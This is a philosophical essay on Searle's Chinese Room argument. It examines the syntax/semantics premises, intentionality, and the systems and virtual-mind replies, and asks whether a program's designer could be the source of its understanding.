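# Searle's Chinese Room and whether the room's designer supplies the understanding

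## Searle's argument and the terms needed to judge it

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published in 1980 to argue that running a computer program can never, by itself, produce understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a book of rules to answer written questions in Chinese, so well that people outside take him for a native speaker. Many of Searle's critics have looked for something in the room that might understand Chinese even though the man does not. Another response is that an artefact can be about something only because of the conscious mind that made it, so any meaning in the room's answers comes from, or belongs to, the room's designer. That response is hard to judge without knowing exactly what Searle argued and distinguishing a handful of terms that he and his critics sometimes conflate.

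The suspicion that one could look inside a thinking machine and find no thought there is much older than the computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* traces it to Gottfried Leibniz, who asked his readers to imagine such a machine at the size of a mill. A visitor would find parts pushing on other parts, and nothing that explained a perception. In 1948 the computing pioneer Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a chess program written in plain English for a person to carry out by hand. That person need not know how to play chess, or even that the symbols going in and out are chess moves. In "The Game", a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, writing as A. Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium passing binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. They learn the next day that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.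 Searle's contribution was to imagine himself as part of the machine. He tested any theory of mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked that way.

### The room and its target

Searle aimed his argument at programs of the kind that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote in the 1970s to answer questions about short stories. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle 1980) illustrates the task with a story about a man who orders a hamburger in a restaurant. The hamburger arrives burned to a crisp, and the man storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, any reader will answer no, although no sentence in the story states this. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a stored representation of the sort of thing people know about restaurants, which the Yale group called a "script".

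Enthusiasts concluded from this that the machine literally understands the story and that the program's workings explain how people understand stories. Searle rejects both conclusions, though he adds in a note that he does not take Schank himself to be committed to either. His argument does not depend on the details of Schank's work. He thinks it also applies to ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early conversation program, to SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's language program, and to any computer simulation of human mental life.

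Searle imagines that he is locked in a room and somebody gives him a large batch of Chinese writing. It looks like meaningless squiggles to him, and he is not confident he could tell it from Japanese. Then he receives a second batch of Chinese, with rules in English for correlating it with the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him what Chinese shapes to hand back in response to the shapes in that batch. He fully understands the rules because they are in his own language and identify the Chinese symbols only by their shapes.

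What he does not know is how the people outside describe all this. They call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. The symbols he hands back are "answers", and the English rules are "the program". Every part of Schank's set-up therefore has a counterpart in the room, and Searle is doing the computer's job. (His summary of 1999 is simpler: boxes of symbols, a book of instructions, questions in and answers out. The simpler version is fine for most purposes, but it hides how closely he modelled the original on real programs.)

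As a control, the people outside also give him stories and questions in English, his native language, and he answers those. After a while he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that his Chinese answers are as good as a native speaker's, just as his English ones are. Someone who read only the papers from the room would have no reason to rate one set above the other. But he understands the English questions and knows when one is about a hamburger, while all he knows about the Chinese symbols is which one goes after which.

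The person, the room and the quality of the answers are the same in the control case as in the Chinese case, but the person understands only one of the two languages. So understanding cannot consist in giving the right answers. Both sets of answers pass the Turing test, Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine should count as intelligent if it can pass for human in written conversation, so Searle takes the example to count against that test.

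Searle agrees with the natural objection that "understanding" is vague and comes in degrees. He understands stories in English, less well in French, still less in German, and not at all in Chinese. But he needs only the clear cases, and he holds that a programmed computer, like his car and his adding machine, understands nothing. The objection is stronger when Searle's target is Schank, who in 1978 had given the word a technical sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schank's group counted its program SAM as understanding a story if it could build a linked causal chain representing what took place. If that is all anyone meant by the word, Searle had nothing to refute. By 2015 Schank had moved away from such weak senses and held that no computer understands what people tell it.

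### Strong AI and weak AI

Searle attacked what he called strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, and has it by virtue of its program. He did not object to weak AI, the claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind because they let researchers state and test their hypotheses precisely.

The word "strong" here refers to a claim about understanding, not to a machine's level of ability. A machine that could discuss only restaurants would vindicate strong AI if its program made it really understand them. If a machine only simulated understanding, it would give strong AI no support, even if it outperformed people at everything. Impressive performance therefore doesn't address the claim directly. A defender of strong AI must also argue that such performance requires understanding, and the room is an attempt to show that it does not.

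The phrase "by virtue of its program" also makes Searle's claim narrower than many people suppose. He denied only that a program alone could make a machine understand. He thought that brains are machines that think, and he allowed that a man-made machine could think too if it had the right causal powers.

Searle offers the room as a counterexample to the claim that the computer understands. He also rejects the claim that programs explain human understanding, but more cautiously. He says he has not shown it to be false, only that nobody has given a reason to believe it, though he adds that the example suggests programs have nothing to do with how he understands English. A reader could accept the counterexample and still think that running some program is part of how people understand.

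### Being about something, and understanding what it is about

Intentionality is the philosopher's word for being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a desire for chocolate is about chocolate. Searle defines intentionality as the feature of certain mental states by which they are directed at objects and states of affairs in the world. He contrasts these states with anxiety that isn't about anything. Despite the name, an intention to do something is just one intentional state among many.

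Mental states aren't the only things that are about something. A road sign with the word "Paris" on it is about Paris, but only because people use and read such signs in a certain way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. A driver's belief that Paris lies ahead seems different, because it is about Paris regardless of how anyone else uses or interprets it. This is original intentionality, which Searle calls "intrinsic". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that written and spoken sentences have only derived intentionality, and so do the states of a computer.

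Some talk of knowing and noticing involves no real aboutness, as when people say that an automatic door knows when to open or that a thermostat notices a change in temperature. Searle counts such remarks as metaphor. He says we find it natural to describe our tools in terms of purposes and beliefs because they are extensions of our purposes, and nothing follows about what goes on in the door. This can be called as-if intentionality. It differs from derived intentionality because the road sign really does mean something, thanks to its users, whereas the thermostat doesn't think anything.

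An encyclopaedia is about thousands of things, including volcanoes and the life cycle of the eel, and a reader who took the eel article to be about volcanoes would be mistaken. But the encyclopaedia doesn't understand any of its subjects, because understanding means grasping what words mean, and a book can contain meaningful words without grasping their meaning.

Having meaning is therefore different from understanding it, and assessing the Chinese Room requires keeping the two separate. The sheets of paper that come out of the room plainly have meaning, since a Chinese reader can learn from one that the man in the story did not eat his hamburger. This doesn't show that anything in the room understands Chinese, because a printed page has meaning too without understanding anything. Showing that some words have a borrowed meaning also doesn't show that whoever produces them fails to understand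 them. An English speaker gets the public meaning of "hamburger" from other speakers, and she still understands the word.

Searle's wording is not always careful about whether a computer's symbols have meaning. He writes that they do not symbolise anything, but in the same passage he says that such intentionality as computers appear to have is solely in the minds of the people who program and use them. Both remarks make sense if the first is about what the symbols mean to the machine and the second is about what they mean to us. In his adding example, someone asks for the sum of 2 and 2 and the computer prints "4". The numeral means something to the person at the keyboard, but the computer does not know that "4" means 4. Searle names the users along with the programmers, and nothing in the 1980 paper attributes the meaning to the designer alone.

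Many philosophers accept the division between original and derived intentionality, including Jerry Fodor, who disagreed with Searle about much else, but others reject it. Daniel Dennett holds that all intentionality is derived. For him, crediting people, animals or machines with beliefs is a way of predicting what they will do, and it works or fails in the same way for all of them. Other critics think that a physical thing can be about something without an interpreter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a photograph of Turing, which remains a photograph of him even if everyone who sees it thinks it shows somebody else. These disagreements bear on where meaning comes from, but they give no reason to think that an encyclopaedia understands its contents, since the photograph can be of Turing without understanding anything.

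### The argument in two forms

The thought experiment is a story, and a story needs an argument around it before it can refute anything. The short version is a *reductio ad absurdum*, which takes the opponent's claim and derives something false from it. In the reconstruction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, it runs roughly like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is some program C that gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
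2. I could run C and still not understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The argument is valid, and the room is meant to support its second premise. The word "any" in the first premise is important. If strong AI were only the claim that some machines running C would understand Chinese, a man who ran C without understanding Chinese would not refute it. A single counterexample is enough because strong AI holds that running the program is sufficient for understanding.

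The letter C also matters, because Searle doesn't get to choose the program. The defender of strong AI can nominate any program, including one nobody has yet written, and the second premise must hold for it too. This is why Searle insists that he can have any formal program you like and still understand nothing. It also exposes him to the objection that readers can't properly imagine the case he asks them to judge. Mark Sprevak has questioned whether a person in a room could run just any program. Robert Damper complained in 2001 that a Chinese program able to pass the Turing test was so far beyond existing technology as to be science fiction, and asked what anyone could learn from it. Damper's objection is weaker now, given what language models have been able to do since 2022, but better software doesn't answer Sprevak's, which concerns the man's capacities.

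The most contested word, though, is "system". In the first premise, the system that runs C is supposed to understand, while in the second, "I" don't understand. The argument succeeds if the man is the system that runs the program, but his ignorance may be irrelevant if he is only one part of it, along with the rulebook and the scratch paper. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and so become the entire system, but his critics have continued to dispute this.

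In 1984 Searle put the argument in a more general form, without a room in it:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax on its own neither amounts to semantics nor guarantees it.
4. So programs on their own neither amount to minds nor guarantee them.

Syntax here means the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics means what the symbols stand for. The contrast comes from formal logic. A logician defines symbols and rules for turning strings of them into other strings, and anyone can apply the rules without knowing what the strings are about. The logician has to supply an interpretation separately to give the strings meaning. Searle thought a computer's symbols are in the same position, and in 1989 he wrote that they have meaning only insofar as someone outside the system gives it to them.

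Searle uses the room to support the third premise, arguing that the man has all the syntax there is to have and that no semantics has appeared. But the third premise is about meaning, and the story shows at most that the man does not know what the symbols mean. If "semantics" means having meaning, his ignorance is no evidence either way, since an illiterate printer can set a page full of meaning. If it means understanding meaning, the story is relevant, but it only tells us about the man, and the problem over the word "system" returns.

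Dennett makes a version of this criticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accuses Searle of confusing the claim that semantics cannot come from syntax with the claim that *consciousness* of semantics cannot come from syntax. Searle could reply with his view that original intentionality must at least potentially be conscious. If that is right, a state whose content no one could ever be aware of has no content of its own, and it matters after all that the man is not aware of any meaning. But this link between meaning and consciousness is a further thesis, which the thought experiment does not defend. The original 1980 argument also does not directly support Searle's later conclusions about consciousness.

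The *reductio* form of Searle's argument is about understanding and needs one clear counterexample, while the 1984 form is about content and needs a general principle. One man's experience can illustrate that principle but hardly prove it. Someone could reject the principle because they think the symbols in a computer do have content, and still agree with Searle that nothing in the room understands Chinese.

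### Is a running program only syntax?

The other premise that critics attack is the first in the 1984 version, that programs are purely formal. This may be true of a program on paper, but the claim that programs can think was about running programs. A running program is a physical process in which changes in voltage cause other changes in voltage. Dennett, Margaret Boden, David Cole and David Chalmers have all objected that this is more than "syntax alone".

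Chalmers makes the point with a parody, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion is absurd, and the reasoning has the same shape as Searle's. The argument fails because the premises describe the recipe, while the conclusion is about carrying it out.

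The parody shows that "running a program cannot produce a mind" does not follow from "programs are formal" by logic alone. It's less clear that it rescues strong AI. A recipe specifies ingredients such as flour and butter, which account for much of the crumbliness, but a program doesn't specify what it must run on. Searle points out that the same program can run on an electronic computer, a set of water pipes, or a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones (Weizenbaum worked out the details of this last case). If understanding depended on the material the way crumbliness does, strong AI would be false, because the program alone would not determine whether there was understanding. Searle adds that nobody expects a computer simulation of photosynthesis to produce sugar, or a simulated rainstorm to leave anyone wet.

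The defender of strong AI therefore needs understanding to be unlike crumbliness and sugar, and more like addition, which survives a change of material. A sum is the same whether someone works it out with silicon or with pebbles, and a simulation of adding two numbers does seem to add them. Boden takes roughly this view of the mind. She argues that the information-bearing functions of the brain's biochemistry matter psychologically, rather than the biochemistry as such. Dennett goes further and holds that programming, which reorganises how a thing's states depend on one another, is precisely what could give something a mind, although he thinks it unlikely in practice that the right programs could run on anything except an organic brain. Searle thought understanding was more like digestion or lactation, a biological product of particular causes. The recipe parody can't show which view is right,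 but it does show that Searle's argument depends on his view and that the first premise doesn't establish it.

The 1984 premises omit a further difference between the man and the machine. The man in the room recognises a symbol by its shape and applies a rule to it, but nothing in a computer does this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people may describe the machine's voltages as binary digits and the changes in them as operations on symbols, but the machine does not interpret them at all. People could likewise describe a toaster as a device for rewriting light squares as dark ones, without raising a philosophical puzzle about how syntax produces toast. On this view, if computers ever have states with meaning, that meaning will have to come from their causal connections, so there is no need to explain how bare syntax could produce it.

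In the 1990s Searle took up the same observation and turned it to his own purposes. If the syntax is something people read into the machine, he argued, then computation isn't an intrinsic feature of the world at all. It exists only relative to an observer who treats some physical process as a computation, and with enough ingenuity an observer can do that to anything. His example was a wall. The molecules in it are moving about in so many ways that some pattern in their movements must match the formal structure of WordStar, a word processor of the period. On this view strong AI is worse than false. Whether something has a mind does not depend on who is looking at it, whereas whether something computes does, so a theory that explains minds as computation hasn't got a clear sense. He remarked that the point was obvious and that he should have seen it ten years earlier. (He had come near it in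 1980, when Searle wrote that since everything is a digital computer, brains are too.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Ned Block, Chalmers and John Haugeland all deny that the wall runs WordStar. Chalmers and Block rely on counterfactuals, facts about what would have happened if things had been different. To run a program, a system must be disposed to go through a vast number of possible sequences of states, not just the one that occurs. When someone types a "k" on a computer running WordStar, a "k" appears on the screen. Had she typed a "j", a "j" would have appeared, and the program correctly describes what the machine would have done for every other key as well. Someone might match the molecules in the wall, after the event, to the one sequence of states the computer went through. But nothing anyone could have done to the wall counts as pressing a different key, and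 there is no reason to think its molecules would have moved as the program requires.

Haugeland adds that an implementation must be a causal process that reliably carries out the operations. Symbols must be things a system can write, keep and read back. A pattern someone picks out in a wall after the fact meets neither requirement.

These replies seem to me to succeed against Searle's wall argument. The claim that anything runs any program you like is much too strong, and an interpreter's say-so is not enough to make something a computer. The replies show that there is a fact about whether a machine is running a given program, but not that running it gives the machine any understanding. A defender of strong AI still has to argue for that. Even if it works, the wall argument creates a problem for Searle. If syntax exists only relative to an observer, then the machine on the desk is in itself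 a physical object with causal powers, not a syntactic object, as his critics had been saying since the 1980s. He would then need a separate argument that it has the wrong powers for understanding.

### What philosophers say when asked

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, polled professional philosophers in October and November 2020 and included an optional question about the Chinese Room. The wording in PhilPapers' *Survey Results* is "Chinese room: understands or doesn't understand?" Of the 1,031 respondents who answered, 67.12% accepted or leaned towards "doesn't understand", 17.85% did so for "understands", and 15.13% gave some other answer. These figures exclude 122 people who skipped the question or did not feel familiar enough with it.

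That is a clear majority for "doesn't understand", but the wording leaves unclear whether the question is about the man, the room as a whole, or a mind that the running program brings about. Nearly everyone on both sides agrees that the man knows no Chinese, so most respondents presumably had the room in mind, though the figures can't confirm this. Some could also have chosen "doesn't understand" because they think a program like Schank's could never understand, even if they think a robot with cameras and arms might.

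Another result from the same poll suggests that this worry has some basis. Asked which groups have at least some conscious members, 39.19% of those who answered accepted or leaned towards including future AI systems, more than double the share who said that the room understands. Consciousness and understanding are different things, and the two questions drew slightly different sets of people. Still, some people who deny that the room understands evidently accept or lean towards the view that future AI systems could be conscious.

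The PhilPapers poll is good evidence that Searle's verdict is the usual one among the philosophers who answered, so anyone who says the room understands is in a minority and can't treat the point as common ground. It is much weaker evidence about whether the verdict is true, since the respondents were reacting to the same short story as everyone else, and some of the critics' doubts are about those reactions. The poll had no question about the designer.

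### The order of the questions

To judge whether the designer supplies the understanding, we first need to specify who or what is supposed to understand Chinese. The candidates include the man, the whole room, a mind that the program creates, and the designer, and evidence about one is often no evidence about another. It's easy to show that the man understands no Chinese and that a designer who wrote the rules may understand it very well, but neither fact establishes whether the room understands it.

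The next question is where the meaning comes from. Something must make the room's answers about hamburgers. It could be the person who wrote the rules, the Chinese speakers who read the answers, or some connection between the symbols and the world. One possible reply is that the designer put the meaning there. That would explain the source of the meaning, but it wouldn't show that the room understands anything, since an encyclopaedia can get its meaning from an excellent source and still understand nothing.

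The last question is whether a system could understand if all its meaning came from its designer. That origin might prevent understanding, or it might only explain how the system came to be the way it is.

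## Deciding what is supposed to understand

Roger Schank's claims for his story program already left it unclear what did the understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the title of his 1978 paper attributes understanding to a computer, which is a physical machine, while the body attributes it to the program, SAM. These claims differ because one machine can run many programs and one program can run on many machines. The Chinese Room has even more candidates, and Searle's evidence concerns only the man.

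Most of his critics accept that evidence, but Larry Hauser thinks that Searle moves too quickly from the man's seeming to understand nothing to his actually understanding nothing, and that the man might understand Chinese without being aware of it. Restrepo (2012), in *Computers, Persons, and the Chinese Room*, holds that the man does understand, but leaves the argument for this to a second paper.

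It is hard to see what such understanding would amount to. Suppose someone passes in a note in Chinese saying that the building is on fire. The man looks up the shapes, copies out an alarmed reply and stays in his chair. Any understanding that went into the reply has not affected what he fears or anything else he does. If there is any understanding here, it seems odd to call it his.

### The systems reply

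The most common response to Searle, the systems reply, concedes that the man doesn't understand the story but holds that the whole room does. The man is only one part of this larger system, which also contains the ledger of rules, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols. Georges Rey compares him to a computer's central processor, the component that carries out instructions. Nobody who thinks a computer could understand Chinese expects its processor to understand Chinese by itself. Margaret Boden adds that the man, unlike a processor, is conscious, so readers naturally look at the room from his position and overlook the larger system.

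Searle found it embarrassing even to answer the reply that the whole system understands Chinese. If a man doesn't understand Chinese, he thought, only someone in the grip of an ideology could suppose that the man plus some bits of paper might. But wholes often have abilities their parts lack. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland point out that no single neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English.

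Searle's main answer is better. He imagines that the man memorises the ledger and all the symbols, and does every calculation in his head, so he can leave the room and work outdoors. Searle says that "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him", yet the man doesn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle concludes that if the man doesn't understand, the system can't either, because the system is now just a part of him.

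Having the man memorise the ledger and the paper answers one complaint, that Searle had overlooked them. It also seems fair to assume that nothing is lost by moving them into his head. In an example by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, a man called Otto has a failing memory and writes down in a notebook what other people remember. If a notebook can replace memory in this way, the reverse should also hold, and the man who has memorised the room can do whatever the room could do. This leaves open whether everything that goes on inside the man belongs to him.

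Restrepo thinks the man never needed to memorise anything. "Computer" was once the name of a job, and the people who did it worked through calculations by rote with pencil and paper. An employer could not have refused to pay a clerk by claiming that the real computer was the system of clerk, pencil and eraser. Similarly, a cook who follows a written recipe is still the one who cooks, and a man who shoots someone can't blame the system of himself and the gun. Restrepo argues that the man in the room is therefore the computer, and that the test of the theory is whether he understands.

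Restrepo is right that the man does the computing. If strong AI is the claim that whatever carries out the program thereby understands, then the man is a serious problem for it, with or without his ledger. But a defender can retreat to the nearly as bold claim that carrying out the program brings about understanding, and leave open who or what has it. Restrepo's examples don't help against this version. They concern actions, which we credit to the person who performs them, and they don't show whether performing an action could bring about understanding in something else.

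### From the man to what is inside him

In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, the philosopher Jack Copeland argues that Searle's original argument commits a part-whole fallacy. It moves from the premise that no amount of symbol-shuffling makes the man understand the Chinese questions to the conclusion that no amount of it makes the system understand them. Copeland compares this with arguing that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because Bill, who cleans its offices, has never sold any there. The company might still be Korea's main supplier.

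Memorising the rulebook reverses the direction. The system is now inside the man, so Searle has to argue from the whole to the part, and Copeland identifies the two premises he needs:

1. The system is part of the man.
2. If the man can't understand Chinese, no part of him can.

With these added, the argument is valid. Copeland calls the general form of the second premise the Part-Of principle: if someone can't do a thing, no part of him can. He notes that Searle relies on it without defending it, and he offers a counterexample. Researchers imprint a program on a small patch of a man's cortex without harming any of his faculties. The program proves theorems in tense logic, the logic of "was" and "will be". Wires carry the problems in and the proofs out to a screen, but the man can make nothing of them. A part of him can therefore prove theorems that he can't.

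Searle could reply that the man can prove the theorems after all, since his brain does. But that would mean disregarding the man's report that he can't, and Searle's argument depends on accepting the operator's report that he knows no Chinese. Searle could instead restrict the principle to understanding, and say that the patch of cortex merely produces proofs, as an adding machine produces sums. That is a reasonable reply to this example, but the restricted principle still needs a defence.

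A different case challenges this argument without assuming anything that Searle rejects. In it, surgeons keep a Chinese speaker's brain alive inside the abdomen of a man who knows no Chinese, and connect it to a keyboard. The brain has all the biological powers Searle requires, and it still answers letters from its friends, which the man can't read. Searle might say that the second brain is in the man without being part of him. He would then have to explain why a memorised program counts as part of the man in the relevant sense, and its location inside his skull won't be enough.

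The computer scientist John McCarthy had made a similar point when Searle's paper was still circulating as a draft. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) calls the man Mr Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde knows no Chinese, but McCarthy contends that Jekyll knows it, "provided certain other conditions for understanding are met", though he doesn't list them. He adds that the two characters in Stevenson's novel take turns with one body, whereas in Searle's case Hyde is at work the whole time, interpreting the program that specifies Jekyll.

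David Cole and Ned Block both argue that memorising the program would not turn the man into the system that answers in Chinese. The result would be closer to a case of multiple personality, with one person in the head who speaks only English and another who speaks only Chinese. We could not then infer from the English speaker's ignorance of Chinese that the other person doesn't understand it.

Searle had considered a version of this in 1980, in which the man contains one subsystem for English and another for Chinese. He answered that the two are not remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But the English speaker is the one who sees Chinese characters as squiggles. Searle attributes the man's knowledge of the symbols to the Chinese subsystem, and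 in his next sentence he calls that subsystem "he". The subsystem wouldn't see squiggles whether it understood Chinese or understood nothing.

Searle has another argument that doesn't depend on this slip. The only reason he can find to believe in a subsystem that understands Chinese is that the answers are right and a program produces them. If that were enough, he says, his stomach would understand things too, because at some level of description it takes in information, processes it and runs any number of programs. The comparison is unfair to the better versions of the systems reply. In those versions, the system understands because it runs a particular kind of program, one that can keep up a conversation in Chinese, and no stomach does that. But Searle is right that the burden of proof is on the reply's defenders, because pointing out that there could be a second understander in the man's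 head is not a reason to believe there is one.

The fullest defence of Searle on this point comes from Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal that published Searle's paper. In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, Harnad (2001) rebuilds the argument around the fact that the same program can run on very different things, including a man. Ordinarily we can't check whether another mind understands. But if having a certain mind only means running a certain program, anyone can make what Harnad calls "Searle's Periscope" by running that program and checking whether they now understand.

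The periscope, however, lets the man inspect only his own mind. He would find no understanding there whether the program created it in a second subject or created none at all. Harnad dismisses a second, hidden understander as ad hoc, remarking that similar speculations could rescue creationism. He concedes that such possibilities show that Searle's argument "is not a proof", but maintains that it is still the only plausible prediction from what we know.

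Harnad admits that the argument works only if understanding is conscious, which Searle did not admit openly. The man's testimony is useful because people can usually tell whether they understand a language. If a system could understand without being conscious, the man would have no experience to look for. Harnad replies that nobody would describe a lifetime of exchanging letters one can't read as understanding them; he thinks it would be more like sleepwalking. That is a good reason to say the man doesn't understand, but it doesn't rule out a second subject in his head, because the letter-writer in Harnad's example is again the man.

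### A mind that the program creates

Some critics think the systems reply also picks the wrong candidate. Marvin Minsky, and Aaron Sloman with Monica Croucher, suggested in 1980 that a running program might create a new mind, distinct from the machine and from whoever operates it. On this view, called the virtual mind reply, we should ask whether running the program creates any understanding of Chinese, rather than whether the man or the room understands it. Tim Maudlin took up the suggestion in 1989 and wrote that Searle had done nothing to rule out two separate minds existing at once in the same physical system.

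In computing, something called "virtual" can be real. A single computer can run a program that behaves like a second computer, with its own files and faults. In *Searle's Inside Man*, the blog essayist Zinbiel compares the memorised rulebook to a Windows machine emulating an Android phone. The Windows machine carries out all the emulated phone's operations, but that doesn't put the phone's contacts in the Windows address book.

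Cole gives two arguments for distinguishing the virtual mind from the other candidates. In the first, he considers what people outside the room might ask. Searle's examples are all about a man in a restaurant, but a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker would also have to answer questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The room's answers are not about Searle's height or breakfast, and his memories, opinions and tastes play no part in producing them. So if anyone understands the questions and means the answers, it isn't Searle.

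Cole's other argument aims to show that the whole system isn't what understands either. Imagine one program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers describe one childhood and set of opinions, and the Korean answers describe quite different ones. In each language, the program denies knowing the other. If there are minds behind these answers, there must be two, because a single mind can't both know Chinese but no Korean and know Korean but no Chinese. But there is only one operator and one room. Two different minds can't both be identical with the same room, and there is no reason to identify the room with one rather than the other, so it makes more sense to say that the room produces both minds without being identical with either.

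Cole has shown that a mind produced by the program would be distinct from the man and from the room, but he needs something more to show that the program produces one. A novelist can write letters from two characters who have different memories and have never heard of each other, but the characters aren't real, however consistent the letters are. Cole's own comparison is with characters in a video game, one clever and fluent in Chinese, the other stupid and able to speak only English. The games console is neither character, but few people would say that the clever one understands Chinese.

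The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose enlarges the room to the size of India and has the country's inhabitants carry out the program together. He argues that it is very implausible that their work should give rise to "some kind of disembodied 'understanding'" that has no effect on the consciousness of any of them. Searle had imagined something similar on a smaller scale, a gym full of English speakers who do the work of the units in a neural network. In Copeland's more detailed description, the men pass one another plastic tokens, green to excite and red to inhibit, using lists of how many to give each person. Copeland agrees that no player would learn Chinese this way, but denies that anything follows about the gym as a whole.

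Cole had already described a case that makes Penrose's incredulity look like poor evidence. He imagines that every neuron in his brain is conscious and knows that it is taking in chemicals from its neighbours and releasing others. If told that together they were producing a man who understands English, the neurons would wrongly find the idea absurd. Penrose and his readers are in roughly the same position when they consider the population of India passing tokens, so their sense that no understanding could result doesn't count for much. The comparison supports no stronger conclusion, though, because we know independently that brains produce minds, but we don't know that passing tokens does.

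### An experiment on virtual minds

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian Kaernbach reported in 2005 that he had tested the virtual mind theory empirically, with negative results. He gave people a task that reproduced Searle's set-up in miniature. The participants learned the rules of a finite field, a closed number system with only a few members. (Arithmetic on a clock face with five hours is an example, where 3 plus 4 makes 2.) Kaernbach replaced the numbers with letters, so that to the participants the rules were about which letter follows from which other letters. At first they could look up the rules in a table, but eventually they had to work from memory, like Searle's man after he leaves the room.

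Kaernbach's participants mastered the rules but did not report knowing what the letters stood for. To test whether they had knowledge they could not report, he compared their reaction times on each problem with those of a control group who knew what the task was about. If the uninformed participants had tacitly grasped the arithmetic, they should have been quick and slow on the same problems as the informed group. They largely were, but Kaernbach could attribute the similarity to memory load and to priming, in which something a person has just seen or done speeds up a particular response. Both would affect someone who knew only the rules. He found no evidence of tacit knowledge of the meaning.

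The experiment supports Searle's premise that people can internalise a set of rules and apply them correctly without knowing what they are about. As a test of the virtual mind reply, it has two weaknesses. First, the reply's defenders claim only that a program rich enough to hold a conversation might create a mind, so they are not committed to finding one in a memorised table of letters. Second, the experiment looked for the missing knowledge in the participants, whom both sides had expected to understand nothing. A virtual mind would be distinct from the participant, and its knowledge need not show up in how quickly the participant presses a key.

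### One answer in 300,000 years

Doing a large language model's calculations by hand would take far longer than the afternoon with a thick book that Searle's story encourages readers to picture. Such a model is a program that writes by repeatedly choosing the next word-piece, which is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. It calculates each choice using its parameters, the numbers fixed by its training. If a model has 70 billion parameters and uses all of them every time, with roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, it performs about 140 billion operations for each word-piece.

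A man who did one operation a second, without sleeping, would need 140 billion seconds, or about 4,400 years, for each word-piece of his answer. He also has to work through the question before he can answer it, and each piece of the question takes about as long. A question of fifty pieces with an answer of twenty would take him some 300,000 years. If he memorised the rulebook first, just reading out its 70 billion numbers at one a second would take 2,200 years.

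No single person could do this. Producing one word-piece would take about 110 operators in succession, each working a forty-year shift. None of them would have carried out the whole program, so none could say, as Searle does, that "the computer is me". Harnad replies that being slow or inept is not a problem in principle, and that seems right, because one can stipulate that the man is immortal and has a perfect memory. But the arithmetic casts doubt on whether readers know what to say about such a man. They have memorized phone numbers without acquiring a second personality, but nobody has experience of holding 70 billion numbers in mind and computing with them for longer than writing has existed.

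The Churchlands illustrated this kind of doubt with an analogy. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagine a critic who waves a magnet in a dark room and claims to have refuted Maxwell, because the moving magnet must produce electromagnetic waves and yet the room stays dark. The magnet does produce waves, but visible light oscillates about 500 trillion times a second and the critic's arm only two or three, so Maxwell's theory predicts that the room will stay dark. Steven Pinker applies the same reasoning to the Chinese Room. He argues that Searle has slowed the computation down so far that people no longer think of it as understanding.

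Daniel Dennett draws a stronger conclusion from the slowness. He holds that speed is part of intelligence. A creature that can't work out what is happening around it quickly enough to look after itself isn't intelligent in practice, however complicated it is inside. So a fast computer might be intelligent even though the man in the room, running the same program, is not.

Maudlin disagrees with Dennett, arguing that extreme slowness doesn't violate any necessary condition on thinking or consciousness. Searle's claim was about understanding, not speed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of extraterrestrials who process information a thousand times faster than we do. Meeting them would not show that we had never understood our own languages. Dennett's point looks strong for an animal that has to escape a predator, but it has much less force for somebody answering letters.

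Dennett's view would also create a problem for strong AI. A program specifies which operations to perform and in what order, but not how fast to perform them. If understanding required a certain speed, running the program would not be enough to produce it, which is what Searle set out to prove. A defender of strong AI as Searle defined it should therefore side with Maudlin and accept that if the fast computer understands Chinese, the 300,000-year version does too.

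The Churchlands' point still holds, because it concerns the person judging the room. Even if slowness doesn't affect whether there is understanding, it may make people bad at recognising it. The man in the room is especially badly placed to judge. Zinbiel compares him to someone reviewing a film after watching it one pixel at a time, and notes that he will have forgotten nearly all the earlier steps by the time he reaches the next. The luminous room analogy has limits, though. We know that the critic with the magnet is wrong because Maxwell's theory relates slow waves to visible light, and instruments confirm it. We have no comparable theory relating computation to understanding, so the Churchlands can show that Searle's intuition might be misleading him, but they can't check whether it is.

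### An open verdict and a wider boundary

These objections don't show that the room understands Chinese, though people often use the systems reply as if they did. Bill the cleaner's sales record is no evidence either way about whether the company sells pyjamas in Korea. Copeland says explicitly that he is not claiming that the system understands, and in the case of Schank's program he thinks it doesn't. The Churchlands agree with Searle that the Chinese Room understands nothing, and attribute this to the kind of program it runs. Even McCarthy, who is happy to credit Dr Jekyll with understanding, attaches conditions.

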